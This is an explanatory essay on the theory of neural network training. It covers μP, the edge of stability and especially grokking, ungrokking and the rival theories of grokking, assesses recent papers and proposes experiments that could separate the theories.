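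Simon and colleagues are optimistic because researchers write the update rule themselves and can record every weight at every step. But millions of weights interact, which makes training difficult to predict. Simon and colleagues concede that no framework can yet reliably use the data and a network's design to calculate how fast loss will fall as the network grows, but they point to successes on narrower questions, including how to set the learning rate and what path gradient descent takes.

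### Learning rates for wider networks

The learning rate controls how far the weights move at each training step. Engineers usually find a good value by trial and error, which takes a lot of compute for a large network. Maximal update parameterisation, or μP, is a set of rules for rescaling the starting weights and learning rates as a network gets wider, so that settings tuned on a narrow network also work on a wide one.

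A short calculation shows why the rescaling is necessary. Suppose an output is a weighted sum of the signals from 100 neurons, where each signal is +1 or −1. If the weights start at random values of ±0.1, most of the terms cancel and the total is typically about 1. With 10,000 neurons, starting weights of ±0.01 give a total of the same size.

The changes from training don't cancel in this way. To raise the output, gradient descent moves every weight in the direction that increases it. If each weight moves by 0.001, the output rises by 0.1 with 100 neurons but by 10 with 10,000. To keep the change in output the same, this layer therefore needs a learning rate 100 times smaller when it is 100 times wider.

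Simon and colleagues trace μP to studies of infinitely wide networks. Theorists first made the initial weights proportional to one over the square root of the width. This led to the "lazy regime", in which the network's outputs change during training but its weights and internal representations barely do. Later theorists made the last layer's weights proportional to one over the width, which forces the other weights to change more, and found that even an infinitely wide network can then learn new representations. μP combines this scaling with matching rules for the other layers.

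μP gives a rule for how the learning rate should change with width, but engineers still have to find the learning rate itself by tuning a narrow network. They can test the theory by checking whether this measured constant still works at other widths.

### The path of gradient descent

The second success depends on how step size affects convergence. Suppose the loss near a minimum is ½*s*x², where *s* is the curvature. A gradient step with learning rate η multiplies *x* by 1 − η*s*. With η = 0.1 and *s* = 15, the factor is −0.5, so each step jumps over the minimum but lands half as far away. With *s* = 25, the factor is −1.5, so each step lands further away than the last. The boundary between convergence and divergence is *s* = 2/η, which is 20 here.

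In 2021, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues reported that training reaches this boundary without blowing up, which one might not expect. When they trained networks on all the data at once, the sharpness, meaning the curvature in the steepest direction, rose to about 2/η and then stayed there. This happened in three kinds of image classifier at various learning rates.

In 2022, Damian and colleagues explained how training can remain at this "edge of stability". Their mechanism can be seen in a loss with two weights,

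$$L(x, y) = \tfrac12\, y x^2 - g y.$$

The curvature in the *x* direction is *y*, and the second term pushes it upwards. Each step changes *y* by η(*g* − ½*x*²), so the curvature rises while *x* is small. Once the curvature passes 2/η, *x* swings back and forth in widening swings, which push the curvature down again. For *y* to stay near one value, *x*² must average 2*g*. With *g* = 0.02, the swings typically reach about 0.2 on either side of zero.

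A central flow is a smooth path through the middle of this zigzag. It leaves out the individual swings but keeps their average effect, which is to reduce the curvature. Simon and colleagues report that in 2025 Cohen's group used central flows to match the whole course of training closely, for several optimisers and realistic networks. Cohen is one of Simon's thirteen co-authors, so this assessment is not independent.

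The value 2/η follows from the learning rate alone, with nothing fitted to the observed path, so it is a much stricter prediction than a curve with adjustable constants. But a central flow starts from the network's actual loss function, so it can't be used to forecast training from a general description of the task. And no one has explained quantitatively why sharpness rises in realistic networks.

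### Explaining what researchers already knew

*Quick Paper Review*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes the learning-mechanics paper as closer to a manifesto than a neutral assessment. The reviewer likes the paper as an overview but thinks its title claims too much, because the field has mainly produced more theory that explains results after the fact. The reviewer considers μP the notable exception, but thinks researchers could have found it by experiment or derived it from a toy model. The reviewer has also heard from engineers that academic theories of this kind had not helped them with large language models.

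Critics can fairly call the explanation of the edge of stability a retrodiction, since Cohen's group observed the phenomenon before Damian's group explained it. But a value such as 2/η has no adjustable constant that could be tuned to fit the observation, which gives it much the same advantage as Einstein's retrodiction of Mercury's orbit. The complaint is stronger as a judgement of how useful the field has been.

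The calculation with 100 and 10,000 neurons needed no theory of infinitely wide networks. Successful learning-rate transfer under μP therefore supports the simple argument about width as much as it supports the infinite-width theory, and by Musgrave's standard it can't favour either. Transfer is still a quantitative prediction from a mechanism, and its simple derivation doesn't weaken it.

Theory can also correct a rule of thumb by showing when it applies. When engineers double the batch size (the number of examples per step), they often double the learning rate too. A mathematical model of plain gradient descent supports this. Simon and colleagues cite a similar analysis for adaptive optimisers, which adjust the step for each weight separately. According to that analysis, engineers who double the batch size should multiply the learning rate by only √2.

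One commenter on *Quick Paper Review* drew a different lesson from the field's lack of practical results, arguing that if sophisticated theories of learning can't explain the largest models, the explanation probably lies in the data, and researchers need a better theory of data. The reviewer replied that researchers had known since 2016 that networks can fit random labels but never generalise from them, so any theory of generalisation already had to account for what the network is learning. The reviewer also asked why a theory of data would be more useful than the theories that had disappointed. Varma and colleagues' experiments support the first part of that reply, since the same network memorises when the answers are random and learns to add when they are sums.

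Simon and colleagues also expect learning mechanics to fail in many small or handcrafted cases, which they accept in exchange for a simple theory of the networks that people care about. A one-layer transformer learning modular addition may be such a case. If so, failure to predict grokking precisely would be weak evidence about whether larger networks can be predicted, and success might not carry over to them either. Three preprints from 2026 nevertheless try to predict grokking quantitatively.

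### How long the delay lasts

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, predict how long a network takes to generalise after it has fitted its training pairs. If weight decay were the only influence, it would multiply every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step, where λ is its strength. The squared parameter norm, *V*, would shrink by a fraction of about 2ηλ per step. Suppose the network generalises when *V* falls to some threshold $V_\star$. The delay is then

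$$T_{\text{grok}} - T_{\text{mem}} \approx \frac{1}{2\kappa\eta\lambda}\,\log\frac{V_{\text{mem}}}{V_\star},$$

where $V_{\text{mem}}$ is the squared norm when training accuracy first reaches 99%. This κ is a correction to the speed at which the norm shrinks and has nothing to do with the κ in the two-circuit simulation. For weight decay by itself, κ is 1.

In the main setting, addition modulo 97 with η = 0.001 and λ = 1, $V_{\text{mem}}$ was about 11,800 and $V_\star$ about 2,500. With κ = 1, the formula gives a delay of roughly 780 steps, but the networks took nearly 3,000. The optimiser, AdamW, partly counteracts weight decay, so the norm shrinks about four times more slowly. Truong and colleagues couldn't derive this factor from AdamW's update rule, so they measured it as κ = 0.252, which gives a delay of about 3,100 steps.

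The simple theory implies a figure of 780, which is badly wrong. The figure of 3,100 is close, but it uses constants measured in the same setting, so the real test is whether those constants work elsewhere. Truong and colleagues took both constants from ten runs in the main setting and applied them to 46 other runs.

The formula's average error was 17.7% across the 26 transformer runs with a different learning rate or weight decay, although the longest time to grok was 41 times the shortest. Time to grok varies by around 20% even between runs with identical settings, so the formula could hardly have been much more accurate. Adding eight runs of a simpler network without attention raised the error only to 18.0%. The preprint presents this as transfer to a new type of network, but four of the ten calibration runs used that type.

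Much of this accuracy comes from the factor 1/(ηλ), and *Omnigrok* had already reported that grokking time varies in this way. Suppose we assume only that the time is inversely proportional to ηλ, and set the constant using the roughly 3,000 steps that the transformer needed in the main setting. This rule misses the median times in the nine other transformer settings by about 23% on average. That figure slightly understates the rule's error, because medians leave out some of the variation between runs. Still, the full formula's advantage over this rule, which has one constant and no norms, seems fairly small.

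The formula did worst when the prime changed. Adding 12 runs with other primes raised the overall error to 23.3%, with average errors of 46% for the prime 67 and almost 70% for 53. For 53, the formula predicts a delay of roughly 2,100 steps, but the median network took 8,100 steps to generalise. Truong and colleagues point out that the threshold changes with the prime, and for 53 they measured it as 1,203 rather than 2,501. With that threshold, the formula still gives only about 3,600 steps, so something else must be wrong too.

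An intervention also casts doubt on the formula. In three runs, the team multiplied all the weights by 0.9 as soon as the network had fitted its training pairs. This cuts *V* by 19%, which should shorten the delay by about 420 steps under the formula. Instead, the median change was an increase of 80 steps, with a 95% interval from a decrease of 353 to an increase of 419. The predicted change lies just outside that interval, though three runs are very weak evidence.

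Truong and colleagues explain the result with a second condition, that the weight vector must turn by a certain angle. Shrinking all the weights equally doesn't change its direction. When they held the norm fixed or switched off weight decay, the vector turned by only about 12° and none of the six networks generalised within 30,000 steps. All three networks trained without these changes did, after their weight vectors had turned by about 47°.

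They also present 47° as a value calculated from a theorem and separately measured quantities, but its agreement with the observed angle depends on an arithmetic error. An appendix gives the sine of the angle as 800/(22 × 109) and evaluates this as 0.73. The correct value is 0.33, which corresponds to an angle of about 19°. The main text gets 47° from a formula that lacks a factor of 2 found in the full theorem. The theorem gives only a minimum angle, so it allows the observed 47° but didn't predict it.

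A version with a fitted constant is more accurate. Across five primes, the sine of the observed angle multiplied by the square root of $V_{\text{mem}}$ was nearly constant. The constant from runs with the prime 89 gives an angle of 47.2° for the prime 97, where the observed angle was 47.8°. The arithmetic error doesn't affect this result, because the constant comes from the observed angles.

### How large a network must be

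In the circuit-efficiency theory, grokking occurs only if the generalising circuit develops more slowly than the memorising one, but the theory doesn't predict when that will be the case. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) measured both speeds in two-layer transformers of many sizes, using half of all modular division pairs for training. They measured the speed of generalising by recording when test accuracy reached 99%, and the speed of memorising by training the same networks on an equally large set of random answers.

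A network can be large enough to store its training answers and still not grok. Song and Ye estimated that their networks could store about 0.785 bits per weight. With the prime 113, there are 6,328 training pairs and each answer takes almost 7 bits, so a network would need around 55,000 weights to store them all. Networks well above this kind of limit still generalised with no delay. A consistent delay appeared only in even larger networks, which memorise faster.

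Song and Ye predicted that consistent grokking would begin at the size where memorising becomes as fast as generalising. Across ten primes from 97 to 139, the predicted and observed sizes had almost the same ranking, with a correlation of 0.988, but the predicted sizes were about 48% too large. This error was visible because they had not fitted a constant to correct for it. It suggests that networks fit real training answers sooner than random ones, which would make random answers an imperfect measure of memorising speed.

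The two sides of this comparison also overlap, because Song and Ye measured the speed of generalising in the same kind of training run that shows whether there is a delay. They add the random-answer measurement, so the test is whether that measurement can stand in for memorising on the real task. When they varied weight decay, the learning rate, the share of data used for training or the arithmetic operation, the predicted and observed sizes remained related but the offset between them changed, so any numerical forecast would need recalibrating for each setting.

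They then fitted a formula to each speed, using five adjustable constants in total. The two fitted curves no longer cross for primes above about 168 (95% interval 149 to 193). If this is right, generalising is always the faster process above that point, and no network size will produce consistent grokking. At 193, 197 and 199, no size they tried showed a delay in all ten runs. But they found five cases of consistent grokking above 168, at the primes 173, 181 and 191.

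This prediction came from curve fits, since the simplified models that Song and Ye built to explain the formulas did not fully reproduce them. It is still surprising, because the fitted data contained no prime at which grokking had disappeared. An extrapolation can therefore produce a novel prediction without a mechanism that accounts for the exact formulas. This prediction supports the idea of a race between memorising and generalising more than it supports the figure of 168.

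### Whether grokking is a phase transition

Researchers often call grokking a phase transition, like water freezing, because the change is so steep. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a steep curve at one system size is not enough to show this. In physics, a small system changes gradually even when an infinitely large one would change abruptly, so physicists study how the change sharpens as the system grows. Bi and colleagues treated the prime in modular addition as the system size and kept the transformer the same.

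Researchers measured how strongly the network's internal representations were concentrated in their five largest directions of variation, then varied the share of pairs used for training. If the change in concentration is a phase transition, it should become steeper at larger primes. A statistic based on the differences between random seeds should also give curves that cross at the same training share for every prime, and the largest variation between seeds should keep growing with the prime rather than level off.

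They found all three. In a broad survey of 13 primes with 50 seeds per setting, the curves crossed at a training share of about 39%. In a finer survey of six primes up to 397, they crossed at about 42%, with less spread. By Akaike's criterion, a formula in which the variation keeps growing scored better than one in which it levels off. The difference was 11.4 in the first survey and 16.8 in the second, or relative likelihoods of about 300 to 1 and 4,400 to 1.

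These ratios are less decisive than they look. Bi and colleagues tested only one formula for levelling off, and each prime supplies only one peak, so the comparison rests on about 13 points in the broad survey and six in the finer one. The primes also cover less than a tenfold range. The team could not establish whether the transition is continuous or involves a sudden jump. The theory of phase transitions predicts the pattern of crossings and growing peaks, but the team measured the crossing points of 39% and 42% rather than predicting them.

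Another problem is that each run lasted at most 40,000 steps of 512 examples, so larger systems could make far fewer passes through their data. With a training share of 39%, the limit allows more than 18,000 passes for the prime 53 but only about 330 for 397. Longer training can matter a great deal, since Varma and colleagues' run on 12% of the data reached perfect test accuracy after about 18 million passes. The boundary near 40% may therefore partly reflect the 40,000-step limit.

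The three teams have released their code, so other groups can attempt the independent replication that such recent preprints need. They could also apply the phase-transition test to ungrokking. Repeating the ungrokking experiment with several primes would show whether accuracy falls more steeply as the task grows.

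## Whether rival theories of grokking predict the same results

Ungrokking favours the circuit-efficiency theory over a rival only if the rival predicts a different result or makes no prediction about the experiment, however steep the fall in accuracy proves to be. A reader raised this issue in 2023 when commenting on the LessWrong forum post that announced the paper, listing the other explanations of grokking and asking which of them could have made the same four predictions.

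Shah replied that most theories of grokking are partial, with implications for a few questions and none for the rest. In his assessment, the theory that networks are slow to learn a good representation has no implications for circuit efficiency or semi-grokking, but it implies that ungrokking should not happen, because the network has already learned the representation. He found that the theories based on large starting weights and on spikes in the loss have no implications for any of the four predictions. He said a random walk among equally good solutions could imply either result, depending on whether the network can leave the general solution after reaching it.

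A theory loses less support by making no prediction about a result than by making a wrong one. In the earlier Bayesian example, ungrokking had a probability of 0.9 under the circuit-efficiency theory and 0.3 otherwise, so observing it multiplies the odds in favor of that theory by 3. Against a rival theory under which ungrokking had a probability of only 0.05, the factor is 18. It therefore matters whether Shah, who was defending his own theory, interpreted the rival theories correctly.

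### Learning a good representation

In *Towards Understanding Grokking*, Ziming Liu and colleagues studied ordinary addition in a small network that gives each number a vector, adds the two vectors and passes the total to a decoder, which picks the answer. Suppose the vectors for 6 and 8 have the same total as those for 5 and 9. A decoder that has learned 6 + 8 = 14 will then also answer 14 for 5 + 9, even if that pair was never in the training set. When both pairs are in the training set, training pushes the two totals together. Liu and colleagues modelled this pressure with a simplified loss proportional to

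$$\sum \lvert E_i+E_j-E_m-E_n\rvert^2,$$

where $E_i$ is the vector for the number $i$ and the sum covers every two training pairs that have the same answer. With enough training pairs, this loss can reach zero only if the vectors are evenly spaced along a line, and the network then gets every pair right. For the numbers 0 to 9, the team calculated that this should start to happen at about 40% of the pairs, and trained networks agreed.

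If a network's vectors are already evenly spaced, removing most of its training pairs only deletes terms from the sum. The remaining terms were already zero, so nothing moves the vectors. The network should therefore keep its spacing, even though a new network could not find that spacing from so few pairs. Shah's reading therefore follows from the paper's own equation.

The decoder might forget some answers instead, but this would not be enough. A random subset of 390 pairs, the smallest in the DeepMind ungrokking runs, omits only about 3% of the 113 possible answers. Still, the simplified loss covers ordinary addition and leaves out the decoder and weight decay, so a fuller version of the theory might make a different prediction.

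Shah was less fair to Liu and colleagues' theory in saying that it does not explain semi-grokking, a late rise to middling accuracy. Varma and colleagues say the same. If the training pairs force only some of the totals to match, the network gets only some of the unseen pairs right, and Liu and colleagues could predict a network's accuracy from its vectors across a range of training-set sizes. Their equation also implies that the vectors settle more slowly when there are fewer training pairs. The theory therefore allows semi-grokking but does not require it, and the circuit-efficiency theory doesn't strictly require it either.

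### Starting weights, slingshots and random walks

*Omnigrok* explains grokking through the parameter norm. It measured the lowest training loss a network could reach at each norm and the corresponding test loss. Training loss was high at small norms and close to zero at all larger ones, but test loss was low only in an intermediate band. According to the theory, a network that starts above this band soon fits its training data but generalizes only after weight decay brings its norm down. In a transformer trained on addition modulo 113 with its norm held at a low value, training and test accuracy rose almost together.

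Shah said that this theory has no consequences for any of the four predictions. That seems right for ungrokking, but the paper comes close to P1. The team argued that a decoder with a poor representation has to learn roughly $p^2$ separate examples, where $p$ is the size of the modulus, while a decoder with a good representation has to learn only roughly $p$. The poor representation therefore needs a larger norm. If $p^2$ is replaced with the number of training examples, memorising requires a larger norm as the dataset grows, while generalising does not. The team used the argument to explain why arithmetic groks without enlarged starting weights, and did not consider what would happen to a trained network on a shrinking dataset.

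Shah added that a strong version of the theory, in which only the size of the starting weights matters, would rule out semi-grokking. *Omnigrok* did not propose that version, since it also gave dataset size and representation a role. Varma and colleagues see large starting weights as one possible reason why a generalising circuit develops slowly, which would make the two theories compatible. But Shah admitted in the comments that he didn't know why large weights should slow the generalising circuit more than the memorising one.

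Thilak and Littwin (2022), in *The Slingshot Mechanism*, studied networks trained with adaptive optimisers. Very late in training, these networks repeatedly switched between stable and unstable phases, which the paper calls slingshots. Without explicit regularisation such as weight decay, grokking occurred almost only at the start of a slingshot. Shah's reading is correct here, but the lack of predictions is hardly a fault, because the DeepMind experiments used weight decay and most of them showed no slingshots. They therefore reveal little about the networks this theory covers.

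The random-walk theory comes from a 2022 blog post by Beren Millidge. Shah thought the theory had a problem whether or not a network can wander away from the general solution. If it can, the network should eventually ungrok even when its dataset stays the same, which did not happen in the DeepMind experiments. If it can't, neither ungrokking nor semi-grokking should occur.

Later evidence has weakened the first half of that argument. In *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, Verma (2026) trained 20 networks for 20,000 epochs on unchanged data, and four lost their ability to generalise. A random walk could also make ungrokking depend on the size of the dataset. With fewer pairs to fit, a network has more ways to fit them without adding, so it is less likely to be on a general solution at any given moment. The better objection to the random walk is still that Nanda and colleagues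 measured steady early growth of the general solution. Shah proposed a random walk to the general solution in 2021 and gave it up for this reason.

### Is ungrokking just catastrophic forgetting?

Ungrokking could also be explained by catastrophic forgetting, which is not a theory of grokking. If ungrokking were an ordinary case of catastrophic forgetting, it would provide no evidence about circuits. Varma and colleagues distinguish the two because ungrokking involves no new examples, has a sharp threshold, and produces an amount of forgetting that does not depend on the strength of weight decay.

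The absence of new examples is good evidence that ungrokking differs from the forgetting seen in the usual experiments, where new material changes the weights in ways that damage the old skill. In ungrokking, the network can already add every remaining pair. Training on those pairs still reinforces addition, which counts against the objection that weight decay wears away any skill that training no longer reinforces.

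The sine-and-cosine method strengthens this point because its logits depend on $a$ and $b$ only through their sum and peak at the right answer by the same amount for every pair. A network that used only this method would therefore get all pairs right or all pairs wrong, and wearing the circuit away would lower training accuracy too. In the DeepMind runs, training accuracy stayed at 100% while test accuracy fell to almost zero, so the networks must have found another way to fit the remaining training pairs. "Forgetting" describes the loss of the old method but doesn't explain why a new one should replace it.

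The sharp threshold is weaker evidence, because anyone would expect a network to forget more when it has fewer examples to practise on.

The weight decay result is harder to explain as ordinary forgetting. If weight decay simply erased the old skill, stronger decay should erase more of it, at least in runs of fixed length. Instead, the accuracy curves for different strengths of decay almost coincided in modular addition. But this result would also follow from any theory in which weight decay determines how fast the network reaches its final state, but not what that state is. One such theory appeared two months after the DeepMind paper.

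### Theories published after the predictions

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, proposed that a network first fits its data in the lazy regime, using the features it started with, and only later learns better ones. They expect generalisation to be delayed when the starting features suit the task badly, the network starts in the lazy regime, and the dataset is large enough for the network to generalise eventually but not so large that test loss follows training loss throughout.

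Interventions support this account of the delay. According to *Position* (2025), which argues for studying simple linear models first, the delay disappears when researchers take a network out of the lazy regime, for example by shrinking its starting weights or outputs, or by enlarging the targets. The lazy-to-rich theory may fill a gap in the circuit-efficiency theory, which does not explain why generalising circuits develop slowly.

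The two theories differ more on ungrokking, in which a network that already generalises stops doing so when its dataset falls below the minimum size for generalising. A grokked network has already learned good features, which fit any subset of its training data. Kumar and colleagues describe a change from lazy to rich training and give no reason for a network to go back. Their theory, like several others, includes a minimum dataset size, so finding such a minimum doesn't favour any one of them.

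Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, come closer to deriving ungrokking. They consider networks whose starting weights are larger than usual by a factor α, trained with a small weight decay λ. The network first behaves like a linear model built on its starting features. Weight decay shrinks the weights roughly as $\alpha e^{-\lambda t}$, so the extra factor has gone by about

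$$t = \frac{1}{\lambda}\log\alpha.$$

With α = 100 and λ = 0.0001, this is about 46,000 units of time. Around then, the network leaves its early solution and moves towards the one that fits the training data with the smallest norm. Lyu and colleagues prove that, as α grows, this change becomes very short compared with the time before it.

They also object to the idea of a special band of norms. In many common networks, multiplying all the weights by the same positive number rescales the outputs without changing which answer comes first. Such a network can therefore give any set of answers at one norm that it can give at another, so the norm alone can't determine whether the network generalises. Circuit efficiency avoids this objection because it compares norms at equal logits.

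Their theory also implies that test accuracy should start out perfect and collapse late in training if the early solution generalises and the solution with the smallest norm does not. Lyu and colleagues built an example using a simple network whose smallest-norm solution relies on only a few inputs, and observed this collapse, which they call misgrokking. The network grokked when three inputs were enough to separate the two classes, but misgrokked when the classes were instead far apart in ordinary distance, which suits a solution that spreads its weight over many inputs.

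Misgrokking differs from ungrokking in that the dataset never changes, but the reasoning behind them is nearly the same. Weight decay moves the network towards the smallest-norm solution that fits its training data, whether or not that solution generalises. If a grokked network is trained further on a small subset of its data, ungrokking therefore follows as long as memorising the subset takes less norm than performing modular addition. That condition comes from the argument behind P1, and Lyu and colleagues have no equivalent for modular addition. P3 follows too, since in the limit of weak weight decay the smallest-norm solution does not depend on λ. The derivation is only an analogy, because the theorem assumes large starting weights and does not cover transformers.

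Within two months of the DeepMind theory, Lyu and colleagues had used a different theory to make a similarly surprising prediction. They derived misgrokking, a sudden loss of generalisation, and produced it, though in a network and dataset they had designed for the purpose.

Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, studied networks trained without weight decay, which often fail to grok. Nothing limits the logits in such a network. If the right answer's logit leads the other 112 by 25, the loss is about 0.0000000016, but 32-bit arithmetic will usually round it to exactly zero, and learning stalls. Prieto and colleagues replaced the exponential function in the loss with one that grows more slowly. Networks then grokked on the common test tasks without any regularisation, and their weight norm did not show the usual rapid fall.

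This suggests that weight decay might help networks grok only by keeping their logits small enough for learning to continue, without favouring one circuit over another. Ungrokking is evidence that weight decay does more than this, because preventing rounding errors would not explain why a network that can add turns into one that memorises.

| Theory | Shah's reading in 2023 | P1: only memorising gets less efficient with more data | P2: ungrokking | P3: weight decay does not affect final accuracy | P4: semi-grokking |
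|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow learning of representations, *Towards Understanding Grokking* | Implies no ungrokking; otherwise no prediction | No prediction | Implies the opposite in its simplified model | No prediction | Allows it |
| Large starting weights, *Omnigrok* | No prediction; a strong version rules out P4 | Close to implying it | No prediction | No prediction | Allows it |
| Slingshots, Thilak and Littwin | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction |
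| Random walk, Millidge | Either rules out P2 and P4 or implies ungrokking on unchanged data | No prediction | Could allow it | No prediction | Could allow it |
| Lazy to rich, Kumar and colleagues | Published later | No prediction | Gives no reason to expect it | No prediction | No prediction |
| Early and late biases, Lyu and colleagues | Published later | No prediction | Suggests it if P1 holds | Suggests it for weak weight decay | No prediction |
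| Numerical instability, Prieto and colleagues | Published later | No prediction | Gives no reason to expect it | No prediction | No prediction |

### Grokking without weight decay

The circuit-efficiency theory relies on weight decay to move norm from one circuit to another, but networks can grok without weight decay. Varma and colleagues call this the biggest limitation of their explanation. They argue that it is incomplete rather than incorrect, because some other pressure may also favour generalising circuits.

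As it stands, this reply makes the theory predict less. Its defenders can infer that the other pressure is strong if a network groks without weight decay and weak if it doesn't, so no result at zero weight decay could count against the theory.

The reply becomes testable again once someone specifies the pressure. Lyu and Li, whom Varma and colleagues cite, show that gradient descent maximises the margin in a broad class of networks. The margin is the right answer's lead over the others, relative to the size of the weights, which is very close to efficiency. A pressure of this kind should favour the same circuits as weight decay, even while the norm grows, so it would not conflict with P3. Grokked networks should then also ungrok without weight decay, at roughly the same dataset sizes as with it. Researchers seldom see this pressure at work, possibly because rounding errors often stall learning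 first.

Some evidence points to a second pressure besides weight decay. *Omnigrok* reports grokking without weight decay in a network that predicts a property of molecules. In a network that classifies images of digits, the time to generalise was inversely proportional to weight decay over part of the range, but at very low weight decay the network generalised sooner than this rule implied. Lyu and colleagues found that a network trained on modular addition without weight decay still eventually generalised perfectly, though the transition was no longer sharp.

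Two experiments from 2026, each by an independent researcher, varied weight decay across many runs. Verma trained four-layer transformers on addition modulo 97. Hardly any of the models grokked within the training time when weight decay was below about 0.016. About 90% or more did when it was between 0.1 and 2.0, and the time they needed fell from 1,090 epochs to 83 as weight decay increased across that range. Training failed completely at a weight decay of 10.

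*Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (Ootani, 2026) reports experiments on a tiny language model, with about 12,000 weights, that was trained further on addition modulo 10. The share of successful runs was 20% with no weight decay, 27% at 0.01, 90% at 0.1 and zero at 1.0. Ootani counted a run as successful if it reached 70% accuracy on unseen pairs, whether or not a long delay came first. The results therefore show that weight decay can help this model generalise, but they are weaker evidence about grokking.

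Neither set of results contradicts P3, even though the outcome depended so much on weight decay. P3 is about the final accuracy of networks that have already learned to add, whereas these networks started without that ability and had a limited time to learn it. The failures at very high weight decay are also consistent with the theory, since a strong enough penalty leaves both circuits too weak to fit the training data.

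Verma's figures are more of a problem for the simplest version of the second pressure, in which it acts like a fixed extra amount of weight decay, $\lambda_0$, and the time to grok is proportional to $1/(\lambda+\lambda_0)$. The times of 1,090 and 83 epochs then give a $\lambda_0$ of about 0.06, and a network with no weight decay should grok after roughly 3,000 epochs. Yet in another set of runs, which lasted 10,000 epochs, only 7 of 40 networks grokked at a weight decay of 0.003. The comparison is rough, because those 40 runs covered four operations and two sizes of network, but it suggests either that the second pressure is weaker than this or that something stops it from working, as Prieto and colleagues would expect.

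It is also possible that norm is a side effect rather than a cause. Lyle and colleagues (2025) note in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* that many researchers have observed a correlation between parameter norm and grokking, but they consider the causal link unclear. The ungrokking experiments changed the dataset and kept the norm penalty in place, so they show that dataset size affects which solution the network ends up with, but not whether the network settles on that solution because of its norm.

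### Which part of the theory earns the credit

Much of the circuit-efficiency theory is older than its predictions. In 2021, Shah suggested that general solutions reach a lower loss than memorised ones, so training would tend towards them. *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent* (Davies, Langosco and Krueger, 2023) proposed that networks learn different kinds of pattern at different speeds, and that the patterns behind grokking are slow to learn but generalise well. It used the same idea to explain double descent, in which test performance improves, gets worse and then improves again. Nanda and colleagues gave a similar explanation of grokking in an appendix and, as *Omnigrok* notes, attributed grokking to limited data combined with regularisation. Shah described the DeepMind paper as basically an elaboration, formalisation and confirmation of their theory.

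The earlier versions had no way to measure what makes training come to favor the general solution. This matters for ungrokking, which a theory can predict only if that preference depends on the size of the dataset and reverses when the dataset is small. If training favored general solutions regardless of dataset size, a network that had found one should keep it. Nanda and colleagues had already given the amount of data a role, and Varma and colleagues turned this into a critical size below which the preference reverses. The confirmed prediction supports that reversal more directly than it supports the general idea all these researchers shared.

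But a theory can predict the reversal without referring to norm. Suppose training tended to produce whichever solution took the fewest bits to write down. A list of 390 answers, each a number from 0 to 112, takes about 2,700 bits and gets longer with every new example, while a program that adds stays the same length. Below some dataset size the list is shorter, so this theory also predicts ungrokking. The same prediction would follow if training favoured low values of any other quantity, provided that the quantity is lower for memorising when the dataset is small and increases with each example for memorising but not for generalising.

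The evidence for norm in particular comes from less striking results, namely the direct measurements for P1 and the rough match between the critical dataset size those measurements implied and the dataset sizes at which networks ungrokked. A theory based on the number of bits would need a further argument to derive that critical size. The claim that the network contains two separate circuits gets the least support, because the reasoning of Lyu and colleagues leads to ungrokking without assuming it.

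### Two experiments that could separate the theories

One useful experiment would test for ungrokking without weight decay, as Filan suggested on AXRP in 2024. At the time, it was hard to get networks to grok without weight decay, but the modified loss from Prieto and colleagues largely solves that problem. Researchers could use this loss to train networks on the whole addition table without weight decay, then continue training them on subsets of different sizes. If gradient descent itself favours efficient circuits, test accuracy should eventually collapse when the subset has fewer than roughly 800 to 1,000 pairs. If the networks keep their accuracy even on 390 pairs, the circuit-efficiency theory applies only when there is weight decay, and some other theory has to explain grokking without it.

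The experiment would need many random starting points and very long runs. Ootani found that changing the number of processor threads, which affects how the computer rounds sums, reversed the outcome of 49 of 300 otherwise identical runs. The number of successes hardly changed, so researchers can rely on the success rate but not on any single run.

A different experiment would test whether norm is the right measure of efficiency. Weight decay normally penalises all weights equally, but researchers could penalise some more heavily, such as those that represent the input numbers. They would first train memorising and generalising networks separately under the new penalty, as the DeepMind team did for P1, and measure how large a penalty each incurs when producing the same logits. From this they could calculate the new critical size, at which the two penalties are equal, and publish it before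 running any ungrokking experiments. If the circuit-efficiency theory is right, the collapse should move to the calculated size. If training instead tends towards the solution that takes the fewest bits, the collapse should stay where it was, because a list of answers is the same length whichever weights the researchers penalise.

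## Whether the theory holds beyond small networks on modular arithmetic

Both of those experiments would use modular addition, so even a decisive result would not show whether circuit efficiency matters in other networks. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, would consider this the more important question. They discuss grokking, double descent and the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that before training, every large network contains a much smaller one that could learn the task equally well if trained alone.

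They argue that none of these findings is a practical problem for people who build AI systems. Grokking occurs mainly on small algorithmic datasets, double descent tends to disappear with suitable regularisation, and finding a lottery ticket generally requires training the full network first. They think explaining such effects may be no more useful than solving a puzzle, but becomes valuable when it improves a broader theory, such as an account of how model size affects generalisation.

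To illustrate their objection, they invented an explanation of their own. They rounded every weight in a network to the nearest whole number and counted the primes. The count closely tracked test performance in both double descent and grokking, mainly because small weights round to 0 or 1, which are not prime, so primes become more common as weights grow. The explanation fits the curves, but adjusting a network's prime weights would not improve the network.

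Jeffares and van der Schaar want falsifiable explanations that make predictions outside the setting in which they were developed. They also ask researchers to rule out confounding factors, such as the choice of metric or the size of the starting weights, and to reconcile their findings with earlier work. The circuit-efficiency theory does much better than prime counting on these criteria, since it predicted ungrokking and experiments could have proved that prediction wrong. But the DeepMind tests covered only modular arithmetic and permutations, so ungrokking shows that the theory extends to new behaviour but doesn't show whether it extends to new kinds of task.

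The best objection to their position is that nobody can tell in advance which explanation will prove useful. They answer that a noisy estimate of usefulness is better than a random one, and that funders routinely make such estimates. This is a reasonable way to choose projects, but it doesn't help much with an existing theory, because we can find out how far it extends only by testing it elsewhere. One of their own examples supports the objection, since work on grokking led Prieto and colleagues to a more stable way of turning logits into probabilities.

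### What the DeepMind team expected

Varma and colleagues expected circuits, efficiency and learning speed to remain useful ideas in realistic networks. But a language model needs many circuits, such as those for spelling, grammar and arithmetic, and they expected these to vary widely in efficiency and learning speed. The sharp change in grokking depends on having only two clusters of circuits, so they had no reason to expect a similar jump in a language model.

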